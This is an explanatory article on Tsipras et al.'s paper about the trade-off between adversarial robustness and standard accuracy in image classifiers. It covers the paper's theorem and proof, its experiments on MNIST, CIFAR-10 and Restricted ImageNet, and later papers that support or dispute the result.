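# "Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" (Tsipras et al., 2019): the theorem and the experiments

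## The question the paper asked

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "panda". Most are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train a network by running labelled pictures through it and adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) asked whether training a classifier to withstand deliberate tampering with its pictures makes it worse at labelling unaltered ones. The paper is by Dimitris Tsipras, Shibani Santurkar, Logan Engstrom, Alexander Turner and Aleksander Mądry, who all worked at MIT.

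### Adversarial examples

Such tampering produces an adversarial example. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) for a picture that the network gets wrong, though it differs from a correctly labelled one by an almost invisible change. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy moved the pixel values of a panda photograph up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The two pictures look identical to a person, but according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the network labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered copy "gibbon" with 99.3%.

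Random noise lowers accuracy far less than adversarial changes of the same size. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Heavy random noise left the digits hardly readable, but a network still labelled 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained this using a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker shifts each of n pixels by a tiny amount ε, always in the direction that pushes the total the wrong way. If the weights have average size m, the total moves by ε·m·n, which can be large even when ε is tiny because images have many pixels. In their experiment, such a change raised the error rate of a linear classifier trained to tell 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that neural networks behave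 linearly enough to have the same weakness.

The term has no agreed definition. Goodfellow (2018), who coined it, prefers a broad one that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake. Tsipras et al. use a narrower, more measurable definition, in which the attacker may change the pixels only by a limited amount.

### Measuring the change and the damage

A picture x is a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, and the change δ is a list of the same length, so the altered picture is x + δ. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any one pixel. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. One change can be larger than another in one norm and smaller in the other. For example, an MNIST digit has 784 pixels. Shifting all of them by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of 2.8, while turning a single pixel from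 black to white gives 1 in both. The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest allowed value of whichever norm is in use.

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an adversary has made the worst change that ε allows. The adversary may also leave a picture unchanged, so true robust accuracy can't exceed standard accuracy, and it can be far lower. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained an MNIST network in the ordinary way to 99.2% standard accuracy. A simple one-step attack with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3 cut that to 6.4%.

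Published figures for robust accuracy tend to be too high. Researchers can't try every allowed change to a picture, so they run a particular attack and count how many pictures the classifier still gets right. A stronger attack may lower that number. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one of the robust networks that Mądry and colleagues trained scored 50.0% against a 7-step attack and 45.8% against a 20-step one.

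### Two losses

Training works on accuracy indirectly, through a loss L(x, y; θ). This is a number that is large when the network with weights θ gives little probability to the correct label y. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the expected loss small:

E [ L(x, y; θ) ]

Here E is the average over pictures and labels drawn from the source of the data. For robustness the quantity to minimise is the expected adversarial loss:

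E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The only difference is the maximum inside the average. For each picture, an adversary who knows the label and the weights picks the most damaging change within ε, and the average is taken over those worst cases.

A network's adversarial loss is at least as large as its ordinary loss, so a network with a tiny adversarial loss also has a tiny ordinary loss. This helps standard accuracy only if some network can reach a tiny adversarial loss. If none can, the weights that minimize adversarial loss may have a fairly high ordinary loss. Tsipras and colleagues set out to examine this possibility.

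### One step of adversarial training

Adversarial training is the usual way to lower the adversarial loss. The paper uses the method of Mądry and colleagues, which alternates between attacking the current network and training it on the resulting adversarial examples.

The attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point within ε of the training picture and computes the input gradient, which records for each pixel how much a small change to it would change the loss. (Ordinary training uses a different gradient, the one with respect to the weights.) Under the ℓ∞ norm, PGD then moves every pixel a fixed small distance α in whichever direction raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value:

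xₜ₊₁ = Π [ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y; θ)) ]

The symbol ∇ₓL is the input gradient, "sign" keeps only the sign of each component, and Π pulls the result back to within ε of the original input. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and his co-authors used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. Suppose a pixel has value 120, its random start is 117, and raising it always raises the loss. The first five steps take it to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth would take it to 129, but the limit is 128, so it stays at 128 for the last two steps.

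The network is then trained on the altered picture with its original, correct label. The optimiser updates the weights to reduce the loss on that picture, as it would for an ordinary one. The weights will have changed by the next time the same picture is used, so PGD has to search again.

To test whether PGD finds the worst change, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures, and the losses it reached clustered tightly with no outliers. They concede that an isolated, much worse point could exist that no gradient method would find, but the result is decent evidence that the training does roughly what the formula specifies.

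### The three datasets

Tsipras and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs. Adversarial training on all of ImageNet was too demanding, so they created Restricted ImageNet by grouping similar classes into a few broad ones and discarding the rest. They describe eight merged classes in the text but list nine in a table: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. This slip appears in both the conference version and the final preprint. The "dog" class alone combines 118 of the original classes, so a network has to tell dogs from birds but not one breed from another, which is much easier than classifying the full ImageNet.

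Unless they state otherwise, the authors use these radii for both training and testing, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Dataset | Network | ε in ℓ∞ | ε in ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | small convolutional network | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 4/255 (about 0.016) | 0.314 |
| Restricted ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 0.005 | 1 |

The MNIST radius looks large beside the others, but as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, an MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, and people can still read a digit when its grey levels change quite a lot.

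### What robustness was known to cost

By 2018, researchers knew that making a classifier robust had drawbacks. The most obvious is longer training. Each PGD step requires a forward and backward pass through the network, so taking seven steps before every weight update makes training take roughly eight times as long, and the 40 steps that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST take far longer. They also found that robust classifiers need larger networks. When they trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every picture the same label, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

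*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that even in a simple model of data, robust learning can also need significantly more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the training algorithm. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) later argued that the extra examples need not all be labeled, because checking whether a prediction stays stable under small changes to the input doesn't require knowing the right answer.

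A developer with enough money can cover these costs. Tsipras and his co-authors asked whether the robust classifier is then at least as good as the ordinary one in every other respect.

### Adversarial training as data augmentation

There was a reasonable argument that adversarial training should raise standard accuracy. Developers routinely add cropped or mirrored copies of pictures to the training data so that the network learns to disregard such changes, a practice called data augmentation. According to Tsipras and colleagues, many people view adversarial training as the "ultimate" form of this practice. A panda with imperceptibly altered pixels is still a panda, so a good classifier should ignore the alteration whether or not anyone is attacking it. Training on the worst-case change, the one that most confuses the network, should therefore teach it the most.

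Early results gave the view some support, though the gains were small and all came from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training of a small network and got its test error below 1.2%, compared with about 1.3% for the best conventional alternative they cite. Goodfellow and colleagues cut a stronger network's error from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger version averaged 0.78% over five runs.

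Other results, however, suggested a trade-off between robustness and standard accuracy. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% standard accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Tsipras and colleagues list that paper and five others, earlier or concurrent, that reported similar effects. One of the five compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found a similar trade-off among networks with ordinary training.

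The drop in accuracy might be due to a small network, too little training data or crude optimisation, in which case better engineering would remove it. The result of Schmidt and colleagues is compatible with this explanation, because in their model a learner with unlimited data becomes both robust and accurate. Tsipras and colleagues argue that the conflict between robustness and accuracy can instead lie in the task itself, so that no amount of data or computing would remove it.

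### Versions and wording

They state this claim more firmly in some versions than in others. They posted the first version to the preprint server arXiv in May 2018 as "There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness", and published the paper under its present name in 2019 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In the ICLR abstract, they write that an inherent tension between robustness and ordinary performance "exists". The abstract on the arXiv listing for the final version has "may exist", although the PDF still has "exists", and the introduction of both versions has "might be fundamentally at odds". The hedge matters because a proof about one artificial task shows that the tension exists for that task, but only that it may exist for photographs. Not everyone who cites the paper keeps the hedge. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its guide to attacks on machine learning,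 writes of "an inherent trade-off between robustness and accuracy" and gives this paper as one of three references.

The paper makes three claims. On a simple artificial task, any classifier with nearly perfect standard accuracy must have robust accuracy close to zero. On real image datasets, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy when there is plenty of training data. Robustness also has a benefit, because a robust classifier's input gradients, and images altered by following those gradients, show features that a person can recognise.

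## A task on which every robust classifier loses accuracy

The first claim is a theorem about an artificial task that Tsipras and colleagues made simple enough to analyse exactly. The task has two labels, +1 and −1, and each input is a list of d + 1 numbers, called features, instead of a picture's pixels.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

A fair coin toss decides the label y. The features then depend on y:

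- x₁ equals y with probability p, which is at least ½, and −y otherwise.
- Each of the other d features is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

The number η is small, of order 1/√d, so each of the d weak features is almost pure noise. For example, if d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and p = 0.95, the sign of x₁ gives the right label 95% of the time, while the sign of a single weak feature gives it 51.2% of the time.

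The weak features predict the label far better together than individually. Averaging 10,000 of them shrinks the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.01, while the mean stays at 0.03y. The average has the wrong sign only when the noise exceeds three standard deviations in the direction opposite to y, so a classifier that outputs the sign of the average is right about 99.87% of the time.

Suppose an adversary can change every feature by up to ε = 0.06. When y is +1, the adversary subtracts 0.06 from each weak feature, which moves the mean from 0.03 to −0.03. When y is −1, the adversary adds 0.06. The average then has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time, so robust accuracy is about 0.13%, even though the change to each feature is small compared with its standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses only x₁ is 95% accurate with or without the adversary, because changing +1 or −1 by 0.06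 can't change its sign.

In the paper's terms, x₁ is a robust feature because it still predicts the label after the adversary has acted. The weak features are non-robust because the adversary can reverse their correlation with the label, even though they predict it on ordinary inputs. Which features are robust depends on ε. If the adversary could change each feature by only 0.01, the average of the weak features would still give the right label 97.7% of the time, more often than x₁ would.

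### The bound

A cleverer classifier might combine the two kinds of feature and do well on both measures. Theorem 2.1 of the paper rules this out:

If ε ≥ 2η, any classifier with standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most pδ/(1 − p).

Here δ is an error rate, not the change to a picture. With p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so each point of standard accuracy above 95% lowers the ceiling on robust accuracy by 19 points:

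| Standard accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 95% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 99% | 19% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% |

The bound also implies that a classifier with robust accuracy R has standard accuracy of at most 1 − R(1 − p)/p. When p = 0.95, robust accuracy of 90% limits standard accuracy to about 95.3%.

In this task, a classifier that switches from the weak features to x₁ loses only about 5 points of standard accuracy and gains about 95 points of robust accuracy. The loss is at most 1 − p, where p is a number chosen when defining the task. "Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" points out that a trade-off exists for any p below 1, but its theorem gives no estimate of how large the trade-off should be for photographs.

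### The proof

The proof needs only one attack, in which the adversary leaves x₁ alone and subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. This changes only their mean, from ηy to −ηy. Let G₊ be the distribution of the weak features when the label is +1, and G₋ their distribution when it is −1. The attack swaps G₊ and G₋.

Now take any classifier. Four probabilities contain everything the proof needs to know about it. Let q₊₋ be the probability that it outputs +1 when x₁ is +1 and the weak features come from G₋, and define q₊₊, q₋₊ and q₋₋ in the same way. Combine them into two numbers (half the size of the ones in the paper):

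a = ½(1 − q₊₊ + q₋₋)

b = ½(1 − q₋₊ + q₊₋)

The number a is how often the output disagrees with x₁ and the weak features when they point to the same label, and b is how often the output matches x₁ when they point to different labels.

On ordinary inputs, the weak features always come from the distribution that belongs to the true label. With probability p, x₁ is right as well, and the classifier makes an error with probability a. With probability 1 − p, x₁ is wrong, and the classifier makes an error if it follows x₁, which has probability b. So

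standard error = pa + (1 − p)b

Under attack, the weak features always come from the wrong distribution. With probability p, x₁ is right, and the classifier succeeds only if it follows x₁. With probability 1 − p, x₁ is wrong too, and the classifier succeeds only if it contradicts both. So

accuracy under attack = pb + (1 − p)a

Multiplying the standard error by p/(1 − p) gives pb + p²a/(1 − p). The first term is the same as in the accuracy under attack. The second is at least (1 − p)a, because p ≥ ½ means that p² is at least (1 − p)². Therefore

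accuracy under attack ≤ p/(1 − p) × standard error ≤ pδ/(1 − p)

True robust accuracy cannot exceed the accuracy under this attack, and it may be lower if the adversary has a better one. An adversary with a radius ε above 2η can use the same attack, so the bound holds there too.

### Why more data cannot help

The proof covers every possible classifier, including one whose designer knows p, η and both distributions exactly. Unlimited data would therefore not remove the conflict, although it does in the model of Schmidt and colleagues.

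The Bayes-optimal classifier gives every input its more probable label under the true distribution, so no classifier has higher standard accuracy. On this task, it multiplies x₁ by ln(p/(1 − p)) and each weak feature by 2η, then outputs the sign of the sum. In the worked example, x₁ gets a weight of 2.94 and each of the 10,000 weak features gets a weight of 0.06. The classifier's standard accuracy is about 99.95%, slightly better than averaging the weak features alone. The attack from the proof reduces its accuracy to about 0.6%. Ignoring the weak features would protect the classifier from this attack but lower its standard accuracy.

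### What training finds

A classifier with 95% on both measures does exist for this task. Theorem 2.2 is about whether training finds it. The theorem concerns a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier that outputs the sign of its weighted sum, w·x. Training chooses the weights w to minimise

E [ max(0, 1 − y w·x) ] + ½λ‖w‖²

The first term penalises inputs on which the weighted sum is wrong, or right by too small a margin. The second penalises large weights. Tsipras and colleagues assume that η ≥ 4/√d, that p ≤ 0.975, and that λ is such that the best weight vector has length 1. (In the worked example, η is 3/√d, which is slightly too small, but 0.04 would be enough.) Under these assumptions, standard training gives standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1% against any ε ≥ 2η. Training on the adversarial version of the loss gives standard and robust accuracy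 of p for any ε below 1.

In the proof for standard training, the best classifier gives the weak features equal weights because they are interchangeable. They then act as one feature z, their sum divided by √d, which has mean 4y and variance 1 when η = 4/√d. This leaves the classifier to divide its weight between x₁ and z. If z got a weight below 1/√2, it couldn't make up for x₁ when x₁ is wrong, and the first term of the loss would exceed 0.016(1 − p). Putting all the weight on z makes that term less than 0.0004, which is smaller whenever p ≤ 0.975. So z gets at least as much weight as x₁ and decides the output more than 99% of the time. An adversary who reverses z therefore controls the output just as often.

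In adversarial training, the worst change to the input is easy to calculate because the classifier is linear. Each unit of weight on a weak feature adds η to the average margin, but the adversary subtracts ε, which is at least 2η. The best weight for every weak feature is therefore zero, so the classifier uses only x₁.

Classifiers trained separately on this task all use the same weak features, so a single change to the input fools every one of them. "Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" suggests that this may be why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

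### Whether photographs resemble the task

The theorem depends on an adversary who can make the weak features of one class look exactly like those of the other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian et al., 2020) tested whether anything similar is possible with real images. It calls a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. The artificial task isn't r-separated for any positive r because its classes overlap: x₁ sometimes disagrees with the label, and the weak features are normally distributed, so they can take any value in either class.

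For each training image, they found the closest training image with a different label, measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm. The table compares the smallest of these distances in each dataset with 2ε, using the values of ε from Tsipras and colleagues' experiments.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | 2ε |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.01 |

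The distances are larger in every case, though only slightly on MNIST. Yang and colleagues first excluded a handful of images from Restricted ImageNet, including three that appear twice, once labeled as a cat and once as a dog.

They then proved that any r-separated distribution has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy at radius r. The classifier gives each input the label of the class with the nearest member. If an adversary moves a picture of a dog by less than r, the result is within r of a dog. It is also more than r from every cat, because the original was at least 2r from every cat, so the label stays "dog". The score used in the proof changes by at most 1/r per unit of distance. They conclude that the trade-off on image tasks is "not intrinsic".

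This is a good objection to reading Theorem 2.1 as a description of photographs, but it has two gaps. One is that the proof concerns every image a class could contain, while the measurements cover only the images in a dataset. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that close pairs must at least be rare, since the test sets contain none. But Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, suspect that datasets "deceptively appear to be well-separated" because they are small, and note that some cats look like dogs.

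An experiment in the appendix of Yang and colleagues' paper makes this gap look serious. They gave the images random labels and measured the smallest distance between differently labelled training images. It was 0.231 on MNIST and 0.125 on CIFAR-10, more than twice the radii they used, 0.1 and 0.031. They correctly stress that the real labels are much better separated than the random ones. But the randomly labelled datasets still pass the test, even though no classifier can predict random labels on new images. At such small radii, passing may show little more than that no two images in the dataset are nearly identical.

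The other gap is that the proof shows the classifier exists, but not how to learn it. The classifier needs the distance to every possible dog and every possible cat, which nobody can compute. Yang and colleagues trained ordinary networks to at least 99.9% robust accuracy on three datasets, but only by including the test images in the training data. Their result shows that a network can represent such a classifier for a known set of images, but not how to learn one that works on new images. Dohmatob and Bietti think gradient descent, the usual training method, is unlikely to find one.

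Tsipras and colleagues partly anticipated this dispute. They remark that even where a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, current models might still get their accuracy from non-robust features, and would lose some of it when robust training removes those features. This is plausible and compatible with r-separation, but it is a weaker claim than the theorem because it attributes the conflict to models and how they are trained, and better methods might remove it.

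### A trade-off only for simple classifiers

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, turned a similar idea into a theorem. He assumes that robust image classifiers exist, since people seem to be robust. Tsipras and colleagues had noted that people score below models on some benchmarks, perhaps because people ignore brittle features. In Nakkiran's task, each of n features equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49, and the adversary may change each feature by up to ½.

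Take n = 40,000. The sum of the features is about 800y, with a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign is almost always right. The adversary can move the sum by 20,000, which easily reverses it. Using fewer features makes a linear classifier less exposed, but also less accurate. For linear classifiers that either count a feature or ignore it, Nakkiran proved that

adversarial error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1

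for some positive constant γ, so adversarial error approaches 100% as standard error approaches zero.

A slightly more complex classifier avoids the problem by rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before adding them. An adversary with a radius of up to ½ can't push any feature past zero, so rounding restores the original values, and robust accuracy equals standard accuracy. Rounding wouldn't help in the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where a shifted weak feature looks like an ordinary one from the other class.

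The extra complexity is sometimes much greater. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022), Li, Jin and colleagues constructed r-separated data that a linear classifier labels perfectly but that no network of reasonable size can label robustly. Their inputs lie on a grid, and the last feature is slightly above ½ for one class and slightly below for the other. An adversary can erase that small difference, so a robust classifier has to fit the labels of the grid points, which need not follow any pattern. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of features, and so does the size of the network required. This is a worst case, and photographs surely have more structure. Li and colleagues also show that a much smaller network is enough when the data vary in only a few dimensions, though its size still grows exponentially with the number of those dimensions.

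Two papers from October 2026 prove results for and against a tradeoff between robustness and accuracy. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) shows that with unrestricted classifiers and sufficiently regular data, the boundary of the best robust classifier lies within a constant times √ε of the Bayes-optimal boundary, or a constant times ε if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth. This limits how far the boundary moves but doesn't directly limit how many inputs change label. The result also doesn't cover the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where x₁ takes only two values. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer trained against an ℓ2 adversary loses standard accuracy on normally distributed classes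 even with unlimited data, except in special cases such as features with equal variance.

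## Accuracy measured in trained models

A trade-off in an artificial task matters more if classifiers trained on real images behave the same way. Tsipras and colleagues looked first at a linear classifier, where they could inspect the weight on every pixel, and then at neural networks.

### Fives and sevens

Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s (label −1) from 7s (label +1) in MNIST. Each of the 784 pixels is a feature, and they measure its correlation with the label as |E[y xᵢ]|. If the two digits are equally common, this is half the difference between the pixel's average brightness in 7s and in 5s.

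Like the weak features in Theorem 2.2, a pixel is worth using under attack only if its correlation is at least about ε. Here ε was 0.2, so a useful pixel's average brightness has to differ between the digits by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The trained classifiers fit this prediction. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels almost uncorrelated with the digit, while adversarial training put none on pixels whose correlation was below a threshold. Some of the weakest correlations are probably due to chance. A pixel that has nothing to do with the digit will still show a small correlation in the training set, just as the numbers of heads and tails in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin typically differ by about 100. Ordinary training uses these chance correlations along with the real ones.

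Tsipras et al. then tried to get robustness without adversarial training. They ranked the pixels by their correlation with the label, kept only the top ones, and trained a linear classifier on them in the ordinary way. Beyond a certain point, adding weaker pixels raised standard accuracy and lowered robust accuracy, as the theory predicts. With only a few strong pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one, so adversarial training hadn't produced the most robust linear classifier.

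The accuracy table for this experiment contains an error, however. In the conference paper, Tsipras and colleagues give these figures for test images:

| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.10% | 14.95% |
| Adversarial | 70.05% | 74.65% |

The second row is impossible if both figures come from the same images, because the adversary may leave a picture unchanged. The final preprint has the same row. The first version of the paper, *There Is No Free Lunch In Adversarial Robustness* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), swaps the two standard accuracies, giving 70.05% for ordinary training and 92.10% for adversarial training. That makes the adversarial row possible, but the ordinary classifier's accuracy then falls from 98.38% on training images to 70.05% on test images, which is hard to believe for a linear classifier on such an easy task. Which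 classifier has the higher standard accuracy therefore depends on the version. The experiment is useful evidence about which pixels each classifier relies on, but its table can't show how much adversarial training reduces standard accuracy.

### Neural networks

The table shows Tsipras and colleagues' results for neural networks against ℓ∞ adversaries, with standard accuracy before the slash and robust accuracy after it, in percent. The MNIST network came from a tutorial, and the CIFAR-10 ResNet had four groups of five residual units, with 16, 16, 32 and 64 filters.

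| Dataset | ε | Ordinary training | Half-and-half training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.31 / 29.45 | 99.43 / 95.29 | 99.36 / 95.05 |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 99.31 / 0.05 | 99.22 / 90.79 | 98.99 / 92.86 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.31 / 0.00 | 99.17 / 89.51 | 97.37 / 89.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 92.20 / 0.99 | 90.13 / 69.10 | 89.64 / 69.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 92.20 / 0.08 | 88.27 / 55.60 | 86.54 / 57.79 |
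| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 92.20 / 0.00 | 84.72 / 37.56 | 79.57 / 41.93 |

On CIFAR-10, the drop in standard accuracy grows steadily with the radius, from 2.6 points at 2/255 to 12.6 points at 8/255. The pattern is similar for ℓ2 adversaries, where the largest radius reduced standard accuracy to 75.75%. The drop also depends on the network, and was 7.9 points at 8/255 for the much wider CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues.

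On MNIST, standard accuracy rose at the smallest radii, to 99.36% under ℓ∞ and 99.41% under ℓ2. These gains are 5 and 10 images out of 10,000, so they could easily be due to chance.

The half-and-half column is a control. Adversarial training normally shows the network only altered pictures, which might by itself lower accuracy on unaltered ones. Tsipras et al. therefore mixed equal numbers of both into each training batch. They report that this slightly raised standard accuracy and lowered robust accuracy by "a roughly proportional amount". This fits CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where standard accuracy rose 5.2 points and robust accuracy fell 4.4. It doesn't fit MNIST at 0.3, where mixing recovered 1.8 of the 1.9 points of standard accuracy lost and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.4 points. Most of the MNIST loss thus seems to come from training without unaltered pictures, so CIFAR-10 is the better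 evidence for a trade-off.

The paper shows its Restricted ImageNet accuracies only in plots, but Yang and colleagues trained their own networks on all three datasets and published the numbers. Their results, in the same format, work as a replication:

| Dataset | ε | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smaller network | 0.1 | 99.20 / 59.83 | 99.31 / 97.21 |
| MNIST, larger network | 0.1 | 99.51 / 86.01 | 99.48 / 98.03 |
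| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 93.81 / 0.00 | 83.51 / 43.51 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 93.47 / 7.89 | 90.33 / 82.25 |

Standard accuracy again fell by about 10 points on CIFAR-10 and hardly changed on MNIST at a small radius. On Restricted ImageNet, robust accuracy rose by 74 points while standard accuracy fell by 3, which many developers would consider worthwhile. Another method in the same comparison, which penalises the network when its loss is sharply curved near a training picture, reached 52.62% robust accuracy on Restricted ImageNet with almost no loss of standard accuracy (93.44%). Yang and colleagues measured these robust accuracies with a 10-step attack, so they might be lower under a stronger attack.

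Yang and colleagues also report accuracy on the training pictures. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 99.84% of them correctly, and about 93% even under attack. It was therefore large enough to be accurate and robust on pictures it had seen, but it did worse on new ones. They conclude that current training methods generalise badly. They tried a common remedy, dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. On CIFAR-10, dropout raised the standard accuracy of adversarial training from 83.51% to 85.20% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged.

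It worked better on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, where one robust method's standard accuracy rose from 92.39% to 95.19% and its robust accuracy from 51.39% to 55.22%. The best ordinary network had 96.66% standard accuracy, so about two-thirds of the gap disappeared. This is good evidence that poor training causes part of the measured drop in accuracy. It doesn't show that poor training causes the whole drop, because a large network could also memorise a finite training set drawn from the artificial task, where the conflict between robustness and accuracy is real.

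### Whether more data closes the gap

More training data should reduce a drop in accuracy caused by poor generalisation, but not one caused by the task itself. Two papers measured the effect of training-set size and reached different conclusions.

Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of each dataset. Adversarial training sometimes raised standard accuracy when there were few images, particularly on MNIST, but lowered it on every dataset when there were enough. A plausible explanation is that accidental correlations do more harm in a small training set, so a method that ignores weak correlations helps. In a large training set, the weak correlations that remain are mostly real, so ignoring them lowers accuracy.

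In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) found that the accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the training set grows. They suggest that it would disappear with infinite data.

The two papers' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. The clearest benefit from adversarial training with little data was on MNIST, while Raghunathan and colleagues' curve is for CIFAR-10, and both papers find that adversarial training lowers standard accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. Their conclusions differ on what would happen with more than that dataset's 50,000 training images. If the accuracy gap is still shrinking at that size, it might reach zero with more data or level off above it, and the curve alone doesn't show which.

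However, Raghunathan and colleagues explain how a gap can arise from limited data alone. They study linear regression, where the goal is to predict a number y = x·θ* from an input x. The true weights θ* make no errors, with or without an adversary. When several sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, training picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length.

The simplest example has three weights, whose true values are (1, 0, 1). Suppose the only training input is (0, 0, 1). Ordinary training picks the shortest weight vector that fits the data, which is also (0, 0, 1). The first weight is wrong by 1, and the second is right only because its true value happens to be zero. Suppose the input (1, 1, 0) is then added with its correct value, 1. The first two weights must sum to 1, and the shortest solution makes them equal, so training gets (½, ½, 1). The first weight's error falls to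 ½, but the second weight is now also wrong by ½.

The extra input's effect on the error for new inputs depends on how large each feature tends to be. Let λ₁ and λ₂ be the average squares of the first two features, and assume the features are uncorrelated. The average squared error is λ₁ before the extra input and (λ₁ + λ₂)/4 after it, so the extra input increases the error whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, the error rises from 1 to 2.75, although the extra example was correct. A third input that determined the remaining direction would reduce the error to zero.

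Adversarial training also adds correctly labelled examples that cover some directions and not others, so the same thing could happen in a neural network. This convincingly shows that a trade-off needn't mean a conflict in the task. It may not account for the whole CIFAR-10 gap, since neural networks are not linear and training doesn't simply pick the shortest weights.

They study a remedy called robust self-training. A developer first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled data, uses it to label many unlabelled pictures, and then trains a robust classifier on both sets. The unlabelled inputs show which directions matter in practice, and the ordinary classifier's labels help keep the robust classifier from drifting in those directions.

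In the example, the method chooses weights that fit both training inputs and keep predictions on typical inputs as close as possible to the ordinary classifier's. These weights are (10/11, 1/11, 1), with an error of about 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in noiseless linear regression the method never has a higher standard error than ordinary training, and that its robust error is equally low.

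The unlabelled pictures for CIFAR-10 came from a larger collection called Tiny Images. Robust self-training beat plain adversarial training on both standard and robust accuracy at every training-set size, and it helped most when labelled pictures were scarce. The unlabelled pictures seem essential. Yang and colleagues tested a version that used only labelled data. Its standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 83.87% to 85.11%, against 83.51% for adversarial training, but its robust accuracy was slightly lower.

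### Testing for non-robust features

None of these measurements directly shows that photographs contain non-robust features. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested for them in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) by building new training sets.

For one of them, they took each training picture, chose a target class at random, and used PGD to make a small change that led an ordinary network to output that class. They then labelled the picture with that class. A picture that still looks like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". Most labels in the new training set would look wrong to a person, and nothing a person can see in the pictures would help predict them.

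A new network trained only on these pictures labelled 63.3% of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, the target was always the next class in the list, so a network that relied on the visible content would consistently give the wrong answer. The new network still labelled 43.7% of the test pictures correctly. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify cats in unaltered photographs.

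They also built a training set with the non-robust features largely removed. For each original picture, they started from an unrelated one and adjusted its pixels until a robust network's internal representations of the two nearly matched. A network trained in the ordinary way on the resulting pictures was considerably robust, though less so than one trained adversarially. This experiment is similar to the one in which Tsipras and colleagues discarded weakly correlated pixels, but it uses photographs.

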